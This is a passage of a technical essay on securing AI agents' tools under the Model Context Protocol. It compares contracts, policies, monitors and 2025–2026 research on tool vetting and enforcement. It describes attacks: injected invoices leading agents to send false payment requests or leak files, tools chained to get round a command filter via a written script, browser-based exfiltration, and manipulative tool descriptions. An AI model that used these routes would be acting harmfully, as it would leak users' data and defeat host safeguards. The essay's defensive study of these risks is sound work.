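The host matches the contract against the policy by searching for an event that the contract allows and the policy forbids. Both counters start at zero and rise by one with each mail, so both always equal *k*. The contract allows a mail only if the domain is `gamma.example` and *k* < 20. The policy forbids it only if the domain is different or *k* ≥ 50. No mail meets both conditions. The contract also allows reading only from the invoice folder, which the policy accepts. The search covers 22 pairs of states, one before the agent reads a file and 21 afterwards (one for each count from zero to 20 mails), and finds no such event, so the contract matches the policy.

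If Gamma lowered its limit to ten mails, the search would find a counterexample in which the agent reads one invoice and then sends eleven mails. The accounts department would know before starting the agent that a run with more than ten mails would stop partway.

Neither specification restricts the text of an email, so an agent manipulated by a malicious invoice could send colleagues a false payment request without violating either one.

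### When two tools break a rule together

Gamma now adds a publishing tool that posts announcements on the web. Its contract allows any post, and rules out reading files and sending mail. Gamma also adopts a rule that an agent must not post anything after it has read a private file:

```
SCOPE Session

SECURITY STATE
  bool private = false;

BEFORE Files.Read(string folder, string file)
PERFORM
  folder.equals("/templates") -> { skip; }
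  ELSE -> { private = true; }

BEFORE Web.Post(string site, string text)
PERFORM
  !private -> { skip; }
```

Both contracts match this policy, because the invoice tool never posts and the publishing tool never reads a file. But an agent with both tools can break the policy by reading an invoice and then posting it.

Android applications could also break a rule together, but only if they could exchange data, for example through the browser's "Share" button in the tests by Costa and colleagues. An agent's tools need no such feature, because their results all go to the same model, which can copy text from one tool's result into a call to another. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the whole session. They cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate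 with the outside. For example, a supplier's invoice can contain both private data and a malicious instruction, and the publishing tool can send that data out.

For this rule, Gamma needs a scope that covers all tools during one task. None of ConSpec's scopes quite does this if the host treats each tool as a separate application. With `Session`, each tool would have its own copy of `private`, so reading an invoice would change only the invoice tool's copy, and the publishing tool could still post. With `Global`, all tools would share the variable, but it would keep its value between runs, so once any agent had read an invoice, no tool could ever post again. The host can get the scope Gamma needs from `Session` if it treats the agent's whole run as one application and the tools as its library.

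The host then has to match the contracts in combination. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the sets of sequences that the two contracts allow, write *C*₁ ∥ *C*₂ for every sequence that results from interleaving one from each. Each contract restricts only its own tool's calls. The condition for a match is

*C*₁ ∥ *C*₂ ⊆ *P*.

It fails here because "read an invoice, post" is one of the interleavings. In general, the combined automaton needs a state for every combination of the contracts' states. The invoice contract has 22 reachable states, so ten tools with similar contracts would have 22¹⁰, or about 27 trillion, combinations.

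Most of these states don't matter for this rule because it doesn't depend on the number of mails. The host could instead label each tool by whether it can read private files and whether it can post, and reject any set of tools that includes both abilities. This is fast and safe, but it ignores the order of events, so it would also reject a single tool that always posts before it reads. Several proposals for new MCP hints aim at labels like these. Five proposals were open as of March 2026, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

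Costa and colleagues' partial model checking, which uses one application's behaviour to derive the policy for the next, would also reject the pair. The invoice tool can read a private file at any time, so once it is installed, the policy for other tools forbids all posts. If Gamma installed the publishing tool first, the policy for other tools would forbid reading private files. Which tool the host refuses would depend on the order of installation, although neither is at fault. The host would also have to repeat the check whenever a server changed its list of tools, which MCP permits at any time.

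A monitor is more practical here. Gamma can install both tools, and the host refuses posts only after the agent has read a private file. The agent can publish an announcement and then handle the invoices. If it handles the invoices first, the monitor blocks even an announcement that has nothing to do with them, just as the monitor for the phone game Snake blocked harmless scores.

Liu tested a way to avoid this. When the agent reads a private file, the runtime returns a handle, a reference that the agent can pass to another tool without seeing the contents. The runtime checks the file's label when the agent passes the handle on. Across 132 test conditions with existing MCP servers, session-wide limits stopped plain-text leaks only by refusing unrelated work too. Handles blocked all the tested leaks and let unrelated work continue. They would suit an agent that only forwards invoices, but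 they don't protect an invoice whose text the model has to read, for example to find out who should approve it.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several recent proposals cover parts of the S3MS procedure of writing, certifying, matching and enforcing.

*Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026) describes a contractual skill as an ordinary skill file with fixed sections for things such as inputs, permissions, actions that need human approval, and required evidence. The file is still written in ordinary language, and Liu stresses that the host's own controls have to enforce it.

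In one experiment, Liu rewrote eight public skills in this form and had two language models grade 1,152 outputs. The rate of critical errors fell from 8.3 to 1.3 percent. The new sections may have helped mainly because they added information. Another experiment compared the contractual versions with ordinary skill files that contained similar information but no contract sections. The contractual versions scored slightly higher with six models and slightly lower with two, so the format itself probably has little effect on the agent's performance, though it may matter more to the people who review the skill.

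*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes behaviour certificates, which list the tools, files and commands an agent may use. The developer can issue the certificate, or a company can inspect the agent and sign its own. The host loads the certificate with the agent and enforces it. The certificate resembles an Android manifest with enforcement. The paper describes a design and reports no experiments.

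Metere's containment proofs come closest to the proofs that S3MS phones could check. A skill declares a set *D* of capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. If *τ* is everything that the agent and the scripts do in a session, and Π(*τ*) is the set of capabilities that appear in it, the proof has to establish

Π(*τ*) ⊆ *D*.

A static analyser works out the most that each script could do. If it can't determine which file a script will open, it has to assume the script could open any file. The host checks each call the model makes and rejects any that needs an undeclared capability. A third method searches short sequences of calls for violations. With ten capabilities and eight calls, there are 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million. The host can recheck the resulting evidence without trusting whoever produced it.

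*D* is a set, so it doesn't specify the order of actions or how many are allowed. A skill that declares reading files and posting to the web may do both in any order, so a containment proof could not rule out Gamma's leak. *D* also couldn't express the limit of 20 mails. Metere implemented all three methods, with 53 unit tests and a demonstration on one sample skill. This shows that the methods can run, but not how many real skills would pass.

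*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) is a separate proposal for deciding which servers a host should use. A server publishes a signed document stating the level of sensitive data it may handle. The host checks that the signature is valid, that the signer may vouch for that level, and that the level is high enough for the task. It then allows only the tools on its own list for that server. The system is in production use, and in Metere's tests it refused every forged document and every attempt to get around the list.

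Like the signatures on Java ME phones, this signature doesn't cover what the tools do. Metere acknowledges that the system can't stop an admitted server from misbehaving within the tools it may offer. The list of tools is still useful. For example, Metere wanted an agent to use Google's Gmail server without being able to delete messages. Google publishes no signed document of this kind, so the list provides the protection for that server.

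Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues, covers enforcement most thoroughly. A language model writes a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so instructions hidden in a web page can't influence the policy. The policy describes permitted sequences of calls, and Sapien turns it into an automaton that also stores the results of earlier calls. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a person on that list, and only the amount received. A contract for a payment tool could not be this strict, because it has to cover every task people use the tool for.

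Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on two sets of tasks. To measure security, they assumed an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal.

| | AgentDojo (short tasks) | Toolathlon (long tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out by a list of allowed tools | 83–87% | 23–35% |
| Attacks ruled out by Sapien | 93–95% | 62–85% |

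The advantage is greatest on Toolathlon, where the attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing the policy took time.

Of the Toolathlon attacks that remained possible, 84 percent depended on the meaning of a text, like the false payment request in Gamma's mails. In the other 16 percent, the policy was looser than necessary. Often it specified the folder but not the exact file, so an attacker could change other files in that folder.

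Sapien's conditions are Python functions, which makes them more flexible than ConSpec guards but, as with PSLang, makes matching undecidable. Gamma therefore couldn't rely on matching to confirm that each new task policy complies with its ban on posting. It could instead run one monitor for the ban and another for the task policy, and allow a call only if both accept it.

| Proposal | Write | Certify | Match | Enforce | Built and tested |
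|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual skills | Fixed sections in ordinary language | – | – | Left to the host | Yes, in three offline studies |
| Behaviour certificates | List of permissions | Developer or company signs | – | Host blocks other actions | Design only |
| Containment proofs | Set of capabilities | Proof that the host rechecks | – | Host checks each call | Built, with one sample skill |
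| Attested admission | Sensitivity level | Signature | Compares two levels | List of allowed tools | Yes, and in production |
| Sapien | Model writes a policy per task | – | – | Automaton checks each call | Yes, on two benchmarks |

None of the five compares a tool's contract with a host's policy as S3MS did. Sapien also assumes, as Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge, that tools behave as their documentation describes. If the invoice tool secretly sent its developer a copy of every file it read, the agent's calls would be the same, so a monitor that checks only those calls would not detect the copying.

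## Testing whether a tool's declaration is true

To catch a tool that secretly copies files, someone has to compare its declaration with its code. This is the S3MS question of whether *B* ⊆ *C*, and MCP doesn't require anyone to check it. In 2026, several research groups tried to make this comparison, mostly using the ordinary-language descriptions that tools already have.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

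Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, studied 10,240 MCP servers, mainly looking for behaviour that the descriptions leave out. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a broader definition of inconsistency on a smaller sample. They selected the Python servers from a collection that other researchers had gathered from several marketplaces. These 2,214 servers had 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had a description they could compare with the code.

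Write *F* for the functions that a description claims and *F*′ for those that the code performs. Write *E* for the side effects that the description discloses and *E*′ for those that the code causes. A tool has a mismatch if

*F* ≠ *F*′ or *E*′ ⊈ *E*.

In a functional mismatch, the code may do more than its description claims, less than it claims, or something else entirely. Shi and colleagues also count a description as a mismatch if it is too vague to compare with the code, such as "Process some data". Undisclosed side effects include heavy resource use, lasting changes to the system and sending data elsewhere.

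Their detector, DCIChecker, works in four steps:

1. It finds each tool's name, input schema and description in the server's code.
2. It collects the tool's main function, the local functions that this one calls (up to three levels deep), and any sensitive operations such as network requests.
3. It asks a language model whether the description and code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent.
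4. If the answers differ, a third prompt has the model weigh the two explanations and decide.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On 400 hand-checked tools, the model found only 47 percent of the mismatches when the prompt asked about consistency. It found all of them when the prompt asked about inconsistency, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2 percent of those with a usable description. The paper's figure of 9.93 percent also includes tools without a usable description in the total. Thirty-five percent of the servers had at least one flagged tool, and 183 servers accounted for 60 percent of the cases.

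The true mismatch rate is probably somewhat higher. The hand-checked sample contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were false alarms, and five of the passed ones had a mismatch. From this, Shi and colleagues calculate that DCIChecker finds 97.5 percent of mismatches. But flagged tools made up half of this sample and only a ninth of the full collection. If 2.5 percent of all passed tools have a mismatch, DCIChecker missed about 380 mismatches and correctly found about 1,830, or 83 percent of the total. About 13 percent of the described tools would then have a mismatch. These estimates are rough because they depend on just five mismatches found among the passed tools.

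### Which mismatches matter for security

The most common problem, found in 35 percent of the flagged tools, was a description that included capabilities the code lacked. This would usually be harmless in a contract, which only sets an upper bound on what the code may do, but in a description it can lead the model to choose a tool that can't do the job.

Undisclosed side effects were the main problem in 25 percent of the cases, or about 3 percent of all described tools. These are the closest equivalent to a false contract. But an exaggerated description can also be dangerous if it promises a safeguard, as some of the examples from Shi and colleagues show:

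| Description | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Submits an order to a trading exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking |
| Runs database queries "safely" on a salaries database | Runs any database command and saves the changes |
| Converts a PDF file on the user's own computer | Uploads the file to an external service |
| Repeats a message | Adds a secret key to the message |
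| Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |

The exchange and salaries tools promise restrictions that don't exist. If a contract included those promises, it would be false too.

A tool's declaration can be false even if its developer isn't malicious. Code changes while its description stays the same, and, as with Apple's privacy labels, a wrong declaration doesn't stop anything from working.

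### Turning mismatches into decisions

Not every mismatch is a reason to refuse a tool. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, therefore separate the evidence from the decision. Their system vets a tool as follows:

1. It reads the description and documentation to establish the tool's stated purpose. It treats these as claims, because the provider wrote them.
2. It runs the tool and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening files or starting other programs.
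3. It runs the tool on typical inputs with simulated outside services, and records what data the tool reads, what it sends and what it changes.
4. If the source code is available, it searches the code for behaviour that did not occur in these runs.
5. It compares the stated purpose with the observed effects and records each disagreement as a fact.
6. A policy uses all the facts to reject the tool, admit it with restrictions, admit it with a warning, or admit it freely.

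The main version of the policy uses answer set programming, in which an author writes logical rules and a solver works out what follows from them. For the PDF converter that uploads its files, the facts might include:

```
capability(pdf_tool, network_access).
effect_mismatch(pdf_tool, undeclared_network_access).
```

A simple rule from the paper rejects any tool that can run shell commands and also has network access:

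```
deny(Tool) :-
  capability(Tool, shell_exec),
  network_access(Tool).
```

The tests show only that the converter's behavior doesn't match its declaration, and each company decides how to respond. One can reject the converter while another admits it and blocks its connections, and neither has to repeat the tests.

Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on eight benign tools and eight malicious ones. The malicious tools were altered versions of real open-source tools and kept the original descriptions. The table shows the decisions as the policy received more evidence.

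| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected | Benign tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Plus system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus observed effects | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The policy did no better than chance when it had only the tools' descriptions. It did best with observed effects, making the right decision for 14 of the 16 tools, or 88 percent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of rejections that were correct with the share of malicious tools that were rejected, was 0.86. Adding the source code helped the policy catch another malicious tool, but the policy also rejected a benign terminal program because it could run code and capture the screen.

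A restricted tool counts as admitted in the 88 percent figure. No benign tool was admitted without restrictions, and the two malicious tools that the policy missed were restricted or came with a warning. How well the system protects a user therefore depends on what the restrictions prevent, which this experiment did not measure.

Replacing the logical rules with a hand-written scoring program or a language model gave the same score when the evidence included observed effects but not source code. The evidence therefore seems to matter more than the method of applying the policy, although 16 tools are too few to be sure.

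ToolGuardian also checks individual calls during a task. In one case it admitted a database tool and a GitHub tool separately, but stopped the agent from reading database records and then updating a GitHub project. It decided all 20 test scenarios correctly, which is weak evidence because the researchers designed the scenarios and rules together. A more informative result came from removing the rules about combinations from the scoring program, which still judged every individual call correctly but allowed four workflows it should have blocked.

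### A gate that relies on contracts

A false declaration can do more damage when a security mechanism relies on it. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, examine this problem in a gate from their earlier work, which controls which tools an agent's model can use. Each tool has a contract that states what it needs before it can run, what it achieves, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The gate uses these contracts to plan the most efficient route to the user's goal, and offers the model only the next tool on that route. It hides a high-risk tool unless the task needs it and the required authorisation is in place, and the model can't call a hidden tool even if it obeys every malicious instruction.

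But the gate has no information about the tools beyond their contracts. Iyer and Suresh Babu therefore argue that it moves the need for trust from the model to the contracts rather than removing it. S3MS phones also depended on contracts being true.

False contracts were tested in a simulation with 100 tools and an agent that follows any malicious instruction it can. When the contracts made a dangerous tool look like part of the route to the goal, the gate offered it and the agent called it in every test. Changing only the risk label was much less effective, because the gate ignores a tool that does not help reach the goal. The reported success rate was zero in one experiment and 25 percent in another. At either rate, the statements about what a tool needs and achieves require the most protection. Raising the gate's penalty for risky tools made no difference.

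Their repair, ContractGuard, adds three checks:

- It accepts a contract only if a trusted party has signed it.
- It compares the contract with a trusted reference copy and restores any field that differs.
- After a tool has run, it discards any effect that the contract does not declare, so the gate cannot rely on that effect in later decisions.

For each of eight high-risk tools, the researchers searched 256 combinations of changes an attacker might make. With only the signature check, or with the signature and reference checks, the attacker could still get the agent to misuse seven of the eight. The eighth was a tool the agent could legitimately use. With all three checks, no attack succeeded. Tests with six commercial and open language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same result for the two kinds of attack they covered. When the contracts were true, ContractGuard removed no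 tools and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

The second check helps explain the perfect score, since it replaces a false contract with the trusted copy before the gate uses it. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that an attacker who can change the trusted copy defeats the whole system. Even if the copy is unaltered, the contract may have been false when someone approved it. The third check does examine the tool's behaviour, but only after the tool has acted. It can keep an undeclared effect out of the gate's plans, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

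### Tools that are safe alone and unsafe in chains

A combination of tools can be dangerous even if every contract is true. In *Agent Smith in Action*, published in November 2026, Zha, Li and colleagues searched for such combinations in 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. They collected the servers between April and July 2025, so many have probably changed since.

The program SCAN-MCP first matches each tool to its code. A language model then identifies where untrusted data can enter a tool and which sensitive operations the tool performs. For every pair of tools on a server, the model also assesses whether one could supply data to the other or make the other's action possible. SCAN-MCP follows these links to find chains of up to four tools.

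In one example, a server has a tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first refuses certain dangerous commands, but it checks only the text of the command it receives. An agent can get around this check by writing a forbidden command into a script and then running the script. Ordinary code analysis finds no connection between the tools because neither tool's code calls the other. They are connected only because the model can call one after the other.

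Another chain used a browser tool's ordinary functions for opening pages, clicking and uploading files to send a private file to an attacker's website. The developers of the affected server first said the problem was outside their security scope, but fixed it about two weeks later.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of suspected problems, of which 8,422 (31 percent) involved chains of tools. Because these problems are only suspected, the figures do not show how many servers are vulnerable. The researchers tried to reproduce all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124, including 19 of the 20 chains. When they ran only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, the harmful effect never occurred. This is good evidence that the danger came from combining the tools, although the 19 chains were on only nine servers.

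The program also misses many problems. Without its filters, it produced far more false alarms but found another 44 real problems in the same sample, so the normal version missed at least a quarter of the known problems. It also searches for chains only within a single server, so if Gamma's invoice and publishing tools ran on different servers, it would not detect that they can together leak an invoice.

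A ConSpec policy for the whole session could break the script chain by forbidding all commands after the agent has written a file, but this would make most programming work impossible. A narrower rule would only forbid running files the agent has written, but ConSpec has no lists, so it can't express this rule for an unlimited number of files.

### Code on someone else's computer

An S3MS phone could add a monitor to any application because it had the application's code. An agent's host has a tool's code only if the tool runs locally. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the entire public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the published versions, 73 percent listed a package that users can install and 36 percent listed a remote address; some listed both. So inlining a monitor is at least possible for most tools.

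A sandbox is a simpler option for local tools. It can deny a tool network access or confine it to one folder, regardless of the tool's code. It can also reveal unexpected behaviour. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. A code analyser missed all seven that used JavaScript because it could not properly analyse that language, but running them in a sandbox exposed them all. However, a sandbox has to permit whatever the tool needs. If a PDF converter legitimately uses an external service, the sandbox can't easily stop the converter from sending that service other files it is allowed to read.

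For a remote tool, the host cannot inspect or rewrite the running program. Even published source code is not enough, because it does not show how the provider has configured the server or whether access controls work there (*Exposed by Design*, 2026).

Remote attestation can partly replace inspection. Some processors can run a program in protected memory, compute a fingerprint of it and sign the result. The host compares this fingerprint with that of a version it trusts. Someone has to audit the source code and compile it to get the trusted fingerprint, which *They don't care about this* (2026) considers beyond most users, though experts could publish the results. Attestation shows the host which program is answering its calls, but someone still has to establish that this program complies with its contract. The protection ends when the program passes data to another computer.

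Without attestation, the host can refuse a call, remove private data from the arguments and check the result, but it can't control what the server does with data it legitimately receives.

### Changes after approval

An application on a phone changed only when the owner installed an update, and the phone could then repeat the check. A remote tool can change between two calls, and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, warns that hosts do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

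Kraishan found that 41 percent of the 8,900 registry servers with more than one version had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the remote address had moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it has no history of changes to them.

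*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports that the descriptions of only 8.6 percent of servers were rewritten over 89 days, according to the summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). Kraishan's figure is 36 percent over eleven months, but it excludes servers with a single version. Counting all servers lowers it to 15 percent, which is compatible with 8.6 percent over the shorter period.

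The usual response is pinning, in which the host records what the user approved and asks again if anything differs. For a local package, the host can record a fingerprint of the code. For a remote server, it can record only the address and the tool definitions, so the code behind them can change unnoticed. Metere's attested admission has the same gap. Frequent legitimate updates are also a problem, because users who have to approve many harmless changes may stop reading them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified or withdrawn 55 percent of the tools in its sample by the latest version.

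A tool's behaviour can change even when its version number does not. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different responses under the same version number, three of them after a reinstallation.

Their own system, ProbeID, detects such changes by testing the tool's behaviour. When the user approves a tool, ProbeID stores its responses to a set of test calls. Later it repeats a secret selection of these calls and rejects the tool if the responses differ too much. In an experiment with altered tools, this reduced the number of tasks with corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9. Some changes passed because none of the stored test calls triggered them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ProbeID can't detect a tool that copies data elsewhere while giving the same responses as before. Test calls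 are also awkward for a tool that sends mail or spends money, unless the provider offers a test mode.

### A declaration that the model reads

On a phone, only the matching program used a contract, so the wording of a false contract could not act as instructions to the phone. An MCP description becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence which tools the model chooses and how it uses them. In tests reported in *MCPXKIT* (2025), descriptions that manipulated the use of other tools, or advertised their own tool as the best choice, succeeded more than 70 percent of the time.

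Such attacks may be rare in practice. Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers, although it recognises only certain patterns and could miss disguised wording. Ordinary exaggeration is much more common. Shi and colleagues found it in about 4 percent of described tools.

A host could separate the two uses of a declaration by matching the formal contract against its own policy and giving the model only a description that a reviewer had approved and the host had pinned. Pinning would stop a provider from adding instructions later, but the reviewer could still miss a false claim. The contract can't replace the description, because limits on emails or files don't show what a tool is for.

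A monitor still blocks forbidden calls when a description misleads the model, but the model may choose the wrong tool among the permitted ones. In the study by Shi and colleagues, one tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates, and calling it would not violate any reasonable policy. Tool results also reach the model as text, and they can change with every call, so nobody can approve them in advance.
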